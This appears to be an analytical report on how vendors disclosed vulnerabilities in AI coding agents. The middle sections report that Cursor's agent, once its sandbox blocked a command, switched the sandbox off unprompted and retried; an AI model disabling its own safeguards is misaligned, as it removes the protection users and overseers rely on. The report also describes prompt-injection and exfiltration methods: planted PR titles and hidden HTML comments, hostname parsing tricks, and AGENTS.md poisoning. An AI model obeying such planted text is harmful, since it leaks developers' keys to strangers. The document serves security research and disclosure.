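The first sentence attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands", meaning the commands that Claude Code runs without asking the user. Some of these commands could read a file and send its contents elsewhere, so the fault was in the harness. GitHub, which assigned the CVE number, filed the flaw under command injection (CWE-78), so a search for the prompt-injection class misses it.

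To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the context window, the text that the model is working with. Coding agents routinely read text written by strangers, and the finder's post on Embrace The Red lists source code, web searches and proposed code changes among the possible routes. A security team could reasonably treat the condition as met for any developer who had worked on outside code.

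All versions before 1.0.4 are affected. A scanner depends on this version range and on the product's name, which varies between databases. The CVE record lists the product as "claude-code" by "anthropics". CIRCL's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) includes NVD's identifier, which uses "claude_code" by "anthropic". OSV's entry under the same title (2025) uses the package name that developers type to install the tool. A scanner that looks for one of these names may miss a record that uses another.

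According to the third and fourth sentences, users with standard automatic updates had already received the fix, and current users were unaffected because Anthropic had forced everyone on a version before 1.0.24 to update. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) nonetheless advises readers to upgrade to "1.0.4 or above". Anyone who chose 1.0.4 would get the fix, but in a version that Anthropic no longer supported.

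The bulletin ends by thanking the finder by their HackerOne username. The CVE record omits the username and lists the discovery source as "unknown", so a researcher who had only that record would have to follow its link to the bulletin to identify the finder's account.

GitHub and NVD also rated the flaw's severity slightly differently, at 7.1 and 7.5 out of 10, both of which count as high. They used different versions of the scoring system, and GitHub assumed that the victim had to do something, such as open a file, while NVD assumed no action was needed. CISA added on 18 August that it knew of no exploitation.

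The bulletin gives no date for the report or the fix. According to the finder's post, Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and described the flaw as fixed on 6 June. GitHub published the CVE record on 16 August, ten weeks after the fix. The bulletin also doesn't mention DNS, only that file contents could leave "over the network", which gives a security team little idea of which logs to search.

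### Do automatic updates make bulletins unnecessary?

The sentences about updates could be used to argue against publishing at all. By 16 August, standard installations of Claude Code had been safe for ten weeks, and Anthropic had forced the remaining users to update. Publishing a notice then might seem to give security teams more work and teach attackers a technique without protecting anyone.

The argument is strongest for a hosted service, where the vendor replaces the only copy. For a program on developers' own machines, it holds only if every copy updates, and many don't. Teams often pin a tool to one version so that its behaviour stays the same. A build server may start each job from a stored system image, with the tools as they were when someone last made the image. Some companies block automatic updates until their own staff have tested the new version.

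Later notices for Claude Code treat automatic and manual updates separately. For example, NVD's *CVE-2025-58764 Detail*, on another way to bypass the tool's approval prompt, reports that users with automatic updates already had the fix, while those who update manually needed version 1.0.105 or later.

Updates also don't reach forks, which are copies of a program's source code that other people change and maintain. In a bulletin on kiro-cli, the command-line version of Kiro, AWS asks anyone with forked or derivative code to add the fix themselves. Its bulletin on symbolic links, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, gives the same advice.

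An update may not take effect immediately. OffSeq, a threat-tracking service that reproduces the October 2025 bulletin for Amazon Q and Kiro, advises users to restart the plugins or applications after upgrading. Old versions can also stay installed after their replacements come out, and in another bulletin AWS asked users to remove one such version of the Amazon Q extension.

People who can't update immediately need to know how to protect themselves in the meantime. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) advises them not to open untrusted project folders, an easy precaution that they couldn't learn about from an updater.

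A forced update like Anthropic's removes much of the problem with old versions, but it can't undo a theft. Suppose a developer opened a stranger's project on 30 May 2025 with a version of Claude Code before 1.0.4, and text planted in the project caused Claude Code to send an access key to an attacker. The stolen key would still have worked after the June update. A scanner wouldn't have raised an alert in August, because scanners normally check only the installed version, which by then would have been safe. To find the theft, somebody would have had to read the notice, work out who had run the old version and when, and search the logs for that period.

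The notice for CVE-2025-55284 gave teams little help with that search. It omitted the date of the fix, so a team couldn't tell which weeks to examine. It also didn't mention DNS, so a team might have checked only its web traffic, which companies often log separately. Logs from May might also have been gone by mid-August. A reader who learns that current users are unaffected may well stop there. The notice could have included one more sentence advising anyone who had opened untrusted material before 6 June to check their DNS logs and replace their keys.

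CVE rule 4.2.2 supports publication in such cases because it recommends publishing when anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. Automatic updates are a good reason to keep a bulletin short and calm, but a bulletin is still needed if the flaw could have exposed something that an update can't restore.

### EMBRACE: five embedded browsers

Much of the same pattern recurred in the autumn of 2026 in a different component, the browser that many coding tools now contain. The agent uses it to preview a web application or read documentation. On 29 October Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers under the name EMBRACE. Each tool broke one of three rules that an ordinary browser follows, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. Under these rules, a web page can't run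 commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows.

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a page in a malicious project could read files anywhere on the disk after one click. In Cursor, a web page could lead the agent to propose a command that ran after the user pressed Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do this. Whether the attack worked depended on the model. In GitHub Copilot, a page could show a false address, such as that of GitHub's own login page.

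Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising. Cornelißen still found the technical details well documented, and compared the vendors' responses with their release notes.

| Tool | Reported | Vendor's response | What users could find by 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, with no reply to the researchers | No advisory and no fixed version number |
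| GitHub Copilot | After the fix | Fixed independently on 13 October | A fixed version, 1.1.29 |
| OpenAI Codex | 27 July | No reply to the researchers; told The Register that it was working on a solution | No matching fix in the release notes |
| VS Code | 10 September | Declined | No matching fix in the release notes |
| Claude Desktop | 23 July | Declined, but accepted another company's report of the same problem | Nothing in the public release notes |

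Cornelißen's account gives no CVE number for any of the five. Cursor's repair is a silent fix, so users who want to know whether their copy is safe have to compare its release date with 1 October, a date given by the researchers. Cursor has issued no notice that would prompt a company to look for damage if its developers visited a malicious page in September.

GitHub's case was less serious and easier to check. Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) reports that the researchers confirmed the flaw in version 1.1.27 on 26 September, so users can at least place the problem between two numbered versions.

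Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever Security's reports because of Workspace Trust, the prompt for developers to confirm that they trust a project's files. Their position has some force, because a trusted project can often run its own code, which could read the disk without the browser. Weizman replied that developers always agree because the tools are unusable otherwise, so the prompt "provides zero protection to the user".

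The researchers have a better argument in the design of VS Code and Claude Desktop. Both restricted a local page to its project folder, but the check didn't cover scripts that the page started in the background. The limit gave users reason to expect that a page would stay inside the folder, even in a project they trusted. The CVE definition includes violations of an implicit security policy, and this looks like one. The argument doesn't apply to Codex, which had no folder limit, although few developers would expect a report they open in a preview window to read their private keys.

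Forever Security published the Codex and VS Code flaws while they were still open, 94 days after its report to OpenAI and 49 days after its report to Microsoft. Waiting longer might have given OpenAI time to finish a fix, but it would have achieved little with Microsoft, which had already declined. On a news site, Cornelißen advised readers not to open unfamiliar local pages in the built-in browsers until the vendors had fixed the flaws. AWS had given Kiro's users similar advice in its own bulletin.

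Anthropic's decision is the hardest to explain. It turned down Forever Security's report of 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. The second report may have been clearer, or a different person may have read it. Three months later, neither Anthropic nor the researchers had said whether a fix existed or which version contained it, so Claude Desktop users couldn't tell whether they were still exposed.

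## Two bypasses of Claude Code's network sandbox

Many attacks on coding agents end with the agent sending a developer's files or keys to an attacker's server. A network sandbox should prevent that even when the model has followed instructions the attacker planted. Claude Code has had a network sandbox since 20 October 2025, and Anthropic has since fixed two flaws that let programs inside it contact servers the user had not approved. The first flaw has a CVE number, but the number is assigned to a library inside Claude Code. The second had no CVE number in the latest listings.

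Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported both flaws and says Anthropic fixed them silently. Anthropic says it found the second flaw and fixed it in a public code change before Guan's report arrived. Guan accepts that order of events, but they still disagree about whether Anthropic should also have notified users.

### What the sandbox promised

Claude Code normally asks before it runs most commands, but people who approve commands all day stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of requests. The sandbox was meant to help with this problem by letting commands run without approval while limiting them to certain folders and servers. *Beyond permission prompts*, the Anthropic post that introduced the sandbox, reports 84% fewer permission prompts in the company's own use.

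The network half relies on a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles all of the sandbox's connections. The user can set an allowlist of domains, and the proxy checks each requested hostname against it. The proxy does not inspect encrypted traffic, according to Anthropic's documentation. If it interprets a hostname incorrectly, nothing else in the sandbox checks where the connection goes.

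The introductory post promised that, in Claude Code, "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". It described only the underlying library, sandbox-runtime, as a beta research preview, so Claude Code users had good reason to rely on the promise.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would stop such an attack, because the instruction came from the user and contained nothing suspicious for the model to detect.

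### An empty list and a misread name

The first flaw affected users who chose the strictest setting, an empty allowlist. Anthropic's documentation said that this setting meant no network access, but the code allowed every connection when the list was empty. Adding a single domain to the list would have turned the filter on. An attacker could exploit the flaw with ordinary connections.

The second flaw affected people whose allowlist had a wildcard, an entry that approves every address ending in a given name. The filter checked the end of the requested hostname, but the operating system stopped reading at a special character partway through and connected to whatever came before it. An attacker could therefore write a hostname that the filter approved but that led to a different server. *Claude Code Sandbox Bypass, When Agent Egress Becomes the Exfil Path*, a post on the blog of the security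 company Penligent, notes that engineers have long known of such mismatches from web filters and firewalls.

Both faults were in the harness, so Anthropic could fix them without changing the model. An attacker would still have needed a way to run code inside the sandbox, and prompt injection is the obvious one. Guan had recently shown that GitHub comments could hijack several coding agents.

*Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026), an article for The Register, lists what an attacker could then have taken, including cloud and GitHub credentials and data from a company's internal services. Penligent notes that a temporary workspace with no stored keys would have exposed much less than a developer's laptop, and that a company's own firewall might have blocked the connection anyway. None of these accounts describes an attack on a real victim, so the public evidence for both flaws is limited to a proof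 of concept.

Guan told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users with a broken sandbox believe they have a boundary. This is partly right. The sandbox replaced most permission prompts, so when it failed, users had less protection than the settings suggested. But those prompts were weak protection if people approved 93% of them, and the sandbox still limited access to files. For users with a wildcard in the list, it also still blocked any program that didn't use the trick. Guan's claim fits the first flaw better, where the network limit was missing altogether.

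### About 130 releases

| | Empty allowlist | Misread hostname |
|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed | Sandbox users with no approved domains | Sandbox users with a wildcard in the list |
| In Claude Code from | 20 October 2025 | 20 October 2025, according to Guan |
| Fix in the library | 24 November 2025, version 0.0.16 | 27 March 2026 |
| Fix in Claude Code | 26 November 2025, version 2.0.55 | 2.1.88 according to Anthropic, 2.1.90 according to Guan |
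| CVE number | CVE-2025-66479, for the library | None in a July 2026 listing |
| Advisory for Claude Code | None | None |

Guan counts about 130 releases over five and a half months that had at least one of the flaws. By Guan's dates, the second flaw was present throughout, and the first overlapped with it for 37 days. The count doesn't measure how many people were at risk, because the flaws affected only users who had turned on the sandbox and had one of the two kinds of allowlist.

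Sources differ on who found the first flaw. Lyons credits Guan with finding and reporting both. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* attributes the first to a different researcher, and the official advisory thanks a GitHub user called bendrucker. Guan's timeline reconciles these accounts: bendrucker raised the problem on the library's public project page on 18 November, and Guan found it independently and reported it privately three days later, with a demonstration in Claude Code. If the timeline is right, anyone who followed the project page could have learned of the flaw eight days before Claude Code had a fix.

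Anthropic and Guan disagree about which version of Claude Code fixed the second flaw. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it committed the fix to the library's public code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan, who sent a report on 3 April, says that the flaw lasted until 2.1.90. According to npm registry times given in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026), 2.1.88 came out late on 30 March UTC and 2.1.90 about 49 hours later. Both versions came out before Guan's report, so Anthropic's claim to have fixed the flaw before he reported it doesn't depend on which version contained the fix.

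Version 2.1.88 also exposed Claude Code's source code through a file that Anthropic had included by accident. The company called this a packaging issue caused by human error, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic then removed the version from npm. Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means* describes a changelog entry for 2.1.88, but by mid-April Anthropic's *Changelog* went straight from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89. A user who read in May that 2.1.88 had fixed the sandbox would have found neither the version on npm nor its changelog entry.

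The removal may explain why Guan names a later version, but not why Guan also counts 2.1.89 as vulnerable, since a fix in one version would normally carry over to the next. The published accounts don't resolve this, so it is safer to treat 2.1.90 as the first fixed version.

### Does the first flaw belong to the library or the product?

GitHub assigned CVE-2025-66479 to sandbox-runtime, not to Claude Code. When Guan asked for a second CVE number for Claude Code, Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library".

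The CVE rules support Anthropic on this point, since a vulnerability in shared code gets one identifier and a product's library update doesn't get another. Passing an empty list to the library was a documented way to block all connections, and the library mishandled it. Claude Code might have qualified for its own identifier if it had used the library wrongly.

The rules also recommend that when a product updates a library, the product's advisory cite the library's CVE number. Anthropic published no such advisory for Claude Code. According to Guan, the release notes for 2.0.55 mentioned only a fix to how the proxy looked up addresses. Anthropic broke no rule, but the recommendation supports Guan's complaint that users weren't told.

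Anthropic was also unusually well placed to tell them, because it makes both sandbox-runtime and Claude Code. The maker of a popular library often doesn't know which products contain it, and the makers of those products may not know that it has a flaw. Anthropic knew which version of the library each Claude Code release contained, so it could have added one line to the release notes with the CVE number and the affected setting.

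Without that line, the record was hard to connect with Claude Code. GitHub's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025), published on 4 December, lists only the library and its fixed version, 0.0.16, and doesn't mention Claude Code or version 2.0.55. A scanner could also miss the link, because until April 2026 Anthropic distributed Claude Code as bundled JavaScript, with many files packed together. A scanner that lists separately installed packages may not detect a library inside such a bundle.

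GitHub rated CVE-2025-66479 at 1.8 out of 10, which gave security teams little reason to investigate. It assumed that an attacker would already have extensive privileges on the machine and could expose only a limited amount of data. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a general-purpose library, but a stranger could try to get code running in Claude Code by planting text for it to read, and the exposed data could include cloud keys.

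In February 2026, GitHub's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* (2026) described a flaw in Claude Code's own code. The feature that fetches web pages had a faulty check on trusted domains, which could make Claude Code contact an attacker's domain automatically. This flaw received its own number, CVE-2026-24052, and a high severity score of 7.1. The two flaws aren't identical, but both defeated a limit on where Claude Code could connect. A team that sorts its work by severity would have handled this flaw promptly and might never have reached the other.

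### A flaw that the vendor found itself

Attributing the second flaw to the sandbox-runtime library doesn't explain why that flaw has no CVE number, because the number should then go to the library, as it did for the first flaw. The library's status as a research preview doesn't explain it either, because the first flaw was in the same preview.

Anthropic told Lyons that it closed Guan's report as "a duplicate of an internal finding" because it had already caught and patched the flaw. Duplication is a normal reason to refuse a bounty. Outsiders usually can't check such a claim because the earlier report is internal, but here the public commit supports Anthropic's date. Guan told Lyons that the timeline was "not the core issue". Guan's complaint was that users had configured a boundary that failed, and Anthropic had published no advisory, CVE number or release note about the failure.

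The CVE rules make no exception for flaws that a vendor finds itself. An allowlist that lets through a server the user excluded is a clear failure of a security control, and Anthropic had enough evidence to write a fix. The rules do bar a CNA from assigning a CVE ID to a flaw that nobody intends to publish. But that rule is difficult to invoke here, because Anthropic's defence that anyone could view the commit amounts to saying that the flaw was already public.

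Guan reports asking about a CVE number and being told that Anthropic had not made a decision about one. Anthropic wasn't yet a CNA, so it would have had to request the number from GitHub, as it had for earlier flaws.

Anthropic does publish advisories for sandbox flaws in Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) reproduces one from 6 February, about a flaw that let sandboxed code create a settings file whose commands would run outside the sandbox after a restart. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, and the advisory credits an outside reporter. GitLab lists another advisory for a flaw that let a sandboxed command and the rest of Claude Code together write files outside the project. A later GitLab entry covers an escape through worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project. These two entries credit people who reported through HackerOne.

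Anthropic also thanks an outsider in its advisory for the empty-allowlist flaw. Of these five flaws, the only one without an advisory is the one Anthropic says it found itself. Five cases are too few to show that this is a policy, and Anthropic didn't describe one in its replies to SecurityWeek or The Register. OpenAI's written CVE assignment policy, by contrast, exempts flaws found internally.

Vendors have practical reasons to treat flaws they find themselves differently. A company's engineers may fix hundreds of weaknesses in a year, many of which no attacker could have reached, and a notice for each would make the important ones hard to find. There is also no deadline to prepare for, because no outside researcher is waiting to publish. These are good reasons to leave out minor flaws, but they are weaker for a flaw that opened a security boundary for five months, because the vendor can't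 know that it was the first to find it.

Anthropic's release notes don't suggest a general habit of hiding security repairs. The notes for 2.1.90 list stricter permission checks for PowerShell, a Windows command line, and a change to protect the privacy of stored address lookups. The notes for 2.1.92, from 4 April, list a repair that restored one of the Linux sandbox's blocks, and those for 2.1.113 label three changes "Security". A copy of the 2.1.90 notes made within hours of release doesn't mention the network sandbox, so Anthropic didn't delete a line about it later. The network sandbox fix reached Claude Code through a library update, so whoever wrote the notes may have seen only a new version number and not known about the fix.

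### What a public commit tells attackers and users

A commit is a recorded change to a program's code, with a short message from its developer. According to Penligent, the developer used this commit's message to name the bypass, explain why the filter accepted the hostname and state where the connection went. The same change closed several related ways of writing a hostname that two programs might read differently.

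An attacker monitoring the library's code could have learned the technique on 27 March. According to Anthropic, the first version of Claude Code with the fix came out four days later. Users who delayed updating stayed exposed for longer, while the explanation remained public.

Part of this is unavoidable because sandbox-runtime is open source. Anthropic can't release a fix without showing the changed code, and a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from it even if the commit message is vague. Openness has also helped. Anthropic says it published the code so that outsiders could audit the boundary, and Guan found the first flaw by doing so. But Anthropic could have kept the change private until a fixed version of Claude Code was ready, then released the code, the update and an advisory together.

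The commit was almost useless as a warning to ordinary users. A developer would have had to know that Claude Code contained sandbox-runtime, follow changes to that library, recognise this one as urgent and work out which release of Claude Code included it. Anthropic and Guan still disagree about which release that was. Attackers have a reason to study library changes this closely and need to succeed only once, whereas a company would have to do it for every library in every tool it uses.

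Users also couldn't learn from the commit what to do about past exposure. Guan advised anyone who had used a wildcard allowlist on a machine with credentials to treat the whole period as "a potential exfiltration event". In practice, that means replacing keys and searching old network logs. The search would be difficult because the bypass used the proxy's own protocol, not ordinary web requests, and basic logs might not show it clearly. A notice in early April would have let teams start this work seven weeks sooner.

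Most users could first have learned of the flaw on 20 May, when Guan published the research and The Register reported it. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response centre, passed on the news the next day in *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), so readers in Thailand had an official notice, though not from Anthropic. Guan told Lyons that vendors could reasonably differ over CVE numbers, "but the advisory is a must".

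The second flaw still seems to have no CVE number or advisory. On 13 July 2026, GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* listed only the first flaw for the library, and in mid-November SecurityWeek's article had no update about a CVE. Guan's publication clearly made the flaw public, so anyone can request a CVE number for it and appeal a refusal to the Root. Because Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July, the request would go to Anthropic first.

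## Coding agents hijacked through GitHub comments

On 15 April 2026, five weeks before releasing the sandbox research, Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University had helped to test. The attack let a stranger take over a coding agent by posting text on GitHub. It made Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent reveal the keys of the projects they worked on.

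All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid bounties for them, but none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Each vendor had a working demonstration of the attack on its own product, which was enough evidence to issue a public notice.

### How a comment could reach a project's keys

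On a public GitHub project, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is usually a bug report, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. The project's owner can automate builds with a service called GitHub Actions by writing a workflow, a file that lists what GitHub should run and when. A workflow can start an AI agent whenever an issue or pull request arrives, without anyone supervising it. The owner gives the workflow the credentials it needs, typically an API key for the model and a GitHub token that lets the agent work on the project.

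In the attack, the workflow copies the stranger's text into the agent's prompt. The agent follows the planted instructions, runs a command that reveals the keys, and posts the result in a comment or a code change. The attacker doesn't need a server to receive the keys, because posting to GitHub is part of the agent's normal job.

Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, a paper of which Guan is also an author, call a workflow hijackable when three conditions hold:

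1. Text from an outsider reaches the agent's prompt.
2. Keys are within the agent's reach while it runs.
3. The agent has tools that can read the keys and disclose them.

GitHub's defaults give some protection against the second condition. Pull requests from outsiders usually come from a fork, and GitHub withholds a project's secrets from workflows triggered by these pull requests. An owner can get around this by using the pull_request_target trigger, which OODA Loop reports most AI agent integrations require for access to secrets. Attackers can also get in through comments.

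The attack on Copilot required someone on the project to assign the issue to the agent. The attacker hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display but Copilot still reads, so the person who assigned the issue would have seen only a harmless request.

### What each vendor did with its report

In October 2025, Guan used HackerOne to report the flaw in Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems. According to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, the tool put the pull request's title directly into the prompt and didn't limit which tools Claude could use. It also passed on every environment variable, including the settings where builds usually keep their keys. In the demonstration, Claude ran the planted commands and posted the keys as a security finding.

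Anthropic asked whether the technique could also take more sensitive data, such as GitHub tokens. This was relevant to the flaw's severity because a stolen model key mostly costs money and exposes files, while a GitHub token may let a thief change the project's code. Guan confirmed that it could. In November Anthropic responded by raising the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical, and paying $100.

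Anthropic then blocked the one command the demonstration relied on and added security considerations to the tool's documentation. It told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that other commands could reach the same keys, but had not attempted a full bypass after the fix, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. A later finding in a related product makes the objection more plausible. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code Action could remove keys from the environment of the commands it ran, but its file-reading tool could still access them.

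Google's agent posted its own key in a public comment after reading an issue containing text disguised as trusted content. Guan lists a bounty of $1,337. In response, Google added warnings to the model's instructions but left the agent's tools unchanged. This is weak protection, because in the version that Fendley and colleagues attacked, the prompt already labelled outside text as untrusted, and they still extracted the credentials.

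GitHub at first closed the Copilot report as "Informative", a label for reports that need no action. It called the problem a known issue that "does not present a significant security risk" and said it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan responded with evidence from Copilot's code, which contained a filter for removing keys from the agent's commands, evidently meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub then reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, describing the problem as a previously identified architectural limitation that it was exploring ways to restrict.

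The failure to reproduce may have been honest. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) compared attacks in real GitHub workflows with the same attacks in three simulators that researchers use to test agents. Of 69 routes of attack, 14 worked on GitHub, where each attack had the same outcome in all five runs. The best simulator missed ten of the 14 and the other two missed all of them, mainly because they didn't put keys where a real build does. A triage team that tests an agent outside its normal setting could miss a working attack in the same way.

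Before 15 April, users of Anthropic's tool could have found a general warning by rereading the documentation. But in the five months or so since the bounty, they had received no notice that the tool had a critical flaw or that a newer version blocked part of it. Google and GitHub had published no advisory.

### Model, harness, defaults or workflow?

In its fix, Google treated the flaw as a problem with the model, which had followed instructions in text it should only have read. That view has some merit, because a model that never followed strangers' instructions would not have exposed the keys. The Next Web describes such flaws more as emergent model behaviour than as bugs in the code, and suggests that this is why vendors have no settled way to disclose them.

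The model could reveal only what the harness let it reach. Fendley and colleagues tested two existing methods for writing prompts that overcome a model's refusals, with a limit of ten rounds per attempt. In Google's agent, both methods got past the defences of two of three Gemini models, but neither got past the restrictions in the harness's code. Both succeeded against a less restricted agent called ask-bonk. The researchers' own method, which first identified the tools and keys each workflow exposed, also got past the restrictions in Google's harness. So harness restrictions do stop attacks that the model doesn't, but partial restrictions may fail against an attacker who studies them.

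Copilot is the clearest case of a harness flaw. GitHub had added three defences outside the model: the filter on keys, a scanner that looked for keys in outgoing code, and a firewall. Guan got past all three. Scanners like this are imperfect at detection, so under the CVE rules a way around one wouldn't normally qualify for a number. The firewall had to allow GitHub because the agent delivers its work there. But the filter had a specific gap. It was supposed to keep keys away from the agent's commands, but it left them in other running programs that those commands could inspect.

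The main fault in Claude Code Security Review was its defaults. The tool only needed to read code and write a report, but it came with unrestricted tools and access to every key in the build. Project owners were also partly at fault if they chose a trigger that gave secrets to outsiders' pull requests. The number of exposed projects depends partly on that choice. Isbarov and colleagues, for example, had to change the trigger in Google's standard workflow before outsiders' pull requests could reach its secrets.

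Anthropic had made similar mistakes in its own projects, so it would be unfair to put most of the blame on those owners. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found that opening a single issue could let an attacker take over public projects that used Claude Code Action. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the action's own repository ran the same workflow, so an attacker could have passed malicious code on to everyone who used the action. One mode of the action checked that the account behind a request belonged to a person, but another did not, and GMO Flatt Security traced the bypass to this difference. Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days of the January report.

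### A warning or a CVE number?

The best argument for a documentation warning is that no update could make these tools safe to use on text from strangers. A CVE record normally names a fixed version. If Anthropic had named the version that blocked one command, customers could have installed it, closed the ticket and kept running an agent with broad access on strangers' pull requests. They needed to be told to change their workflow so that the tool ran only on contributions from people they trusted. Anthropic had also stated a threat model that excluded prompt injection, and the CVE rules let a CNA consider such a statement.

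Even so, the case for a CVE number is stronger. Anthropic had rated the flaw as critical and changed the code in response. Owners who had installed the tool before November, whose keys might already have leaked, had no reason to reread its documentation. They could have learned from a CVE record that the update was only a partial fix and that they also needed to change their settings.

The rules in force at the time supported this. They recommended treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, without the later exception for well-documented ones, and a flaw could receive a CVE ID even without a complete fix. It is useful to tell customers that a tool isn't hardened against prompt injection, but that is a strange limitation for a security review tool, which is meant to read other people's code.

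GitHub runs Copilot itself, so customers would have had no new version to install, but a CVE record could still have given the affected dates, as Amazon's did for Kiro Web. Google's case is less clear-cut, because the only change Guan describes was to the wording of a prompt. But the theft of a working key needed an advisory whether or not Google thought the cause deserved a CVE number.

### What got a number at Black Hat

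In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat security conference. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, points out that Meged tested each agent in its vendor's own repository with the default configuration, so the vendors couldn't blame a customer's settings. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single malicious GitHub issue could start the attacks and that the researchers found the weaknesses in the agents' harnesses.

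Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. The first let a dangerous command pass 23 security checks. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the command line, but Meged extracted secrets through file-reading commands that needed no approval. The third flaw involved Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which could contact the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An attacker could encode stolen data in the site's public download counts.

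That last route has the identifier CVE-2026-54316. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the record to 23 June, about a month before Novee went public, and gives 2.1.163 as the fixed version. Customers therefore had a CVE number and a fix before a researcher publicised the attack, which is how coordinated disclosure is supposed to work. Underhill gives no CVE number for the two earlier flaws, although the first let an attacker run any code on the build machine.

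The record also clearly places the prompt-injection flaw in the fetching tool's overly permissive list of sites, and treats planted text as something the attacker needs to exploit it. GitHub, which assigned the number, could have described Claude Code Security Review the same way. The flaw was that the tool exposed every key in the build to unrestricted commands, and an attacker needed to get text into a pull request's title to exploit it.

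The Gemini CLI flaw is CVE-2026-12537, which Google rated 10 out of 10, the maximum. As in Copilot, the program removed keys from the environment of its commands but left them readable elsewhere. Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when nobody is present to answer questions. Underhill calls this a breaking change, meaning that some existing workflows could stop working until their owners adjust them, so a vendor can hardly make it without telling users.

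OpenAI treated the Codex behaviour as working as designed. Codex takes instructions from a project file called AGENTS.md, and OpenAI's own workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace. An attacker could get the first run to write instructions into the file, and the second run, which had greater privileges, would follow them. OpenAI split its workflow into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input.

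OpenAI's position is defensible in that Codex is supposed to obey AGENTS.md, and the danger came from letting one run prepare the file for another. But the fix protected only OpenAI's repository. Anyone who had built a similar workflow had to find the new documentation and make the same change. Codex also gives the file more authority than ordinary project text, which makes it hard for a repository owner to treat the contents as untrusted.

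In February, Tenable, a security company, reported a flaw in Claude Code Action to Anthropic. When the action worked on a pull request from an outsider, it loaded a configuration file from the outsider's version of the project and started any helper programs listed there. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751* attributes the flaw to the action's settings. In both this case and the Codex case, an agent trusted a file that an attacker could write. The file in Tenable's case started a program directly, whereas AGENTS.md had to influence a model first.

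| Flaw | What failed | Remedy | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | No limits on tools or keys | One blocked command and a documentation warning | None |
| Gemini CLI Action, April | The agent obeyed text posing as trusted | New warnings in the prompt | None |
| Copilot Agent | The filter left keys within reach | GitHub was exploring restrictions | None |
| Claude Code Action | An outsider's file could start programs | New version of the action | CVE-2026-47751 |
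| Claude Code | The fetching tool allowed too many sites | Version 2.1.163 | CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI, August | The filter left keys within reach | New trust rules for unattended runs | CVE-2026-12537 |
| Codex | One run could write instructions for the next | Separate jobs in OpenAI's own workflow | None |

The three flaws with CVE numbers each involved a specific control or setting that failed, and the vendor fixed it in software that customers install. Flaws that the vendor addressed by changing a prompt, a document or its own workflow received no CVE number. The potential damage and the amount of proof don't distinguish the two groups, since almost every flaw in the table could lead to stolen keys and researchers had demonstrated all of them.

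Tying CVE numbers to broken limits makes the records easy to write, but it gives vendors a poor incentive. Claude Code's fetching tool had a list of permitted sites, and the list's failure received a CVE number. Claude Code Security Review had no limits on its tools for an attacker to break, so it has the cleaner public record despite being more exposed. The pattern doesn't explain every case. Anthropic changed code in Claude Code Security Review, but the flaw has no CVE number. The filters in Copilot and Gemini CLI failed in much the same way, yet only Gemini CLI's failure has one.

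### What a bulletin could have told project owners

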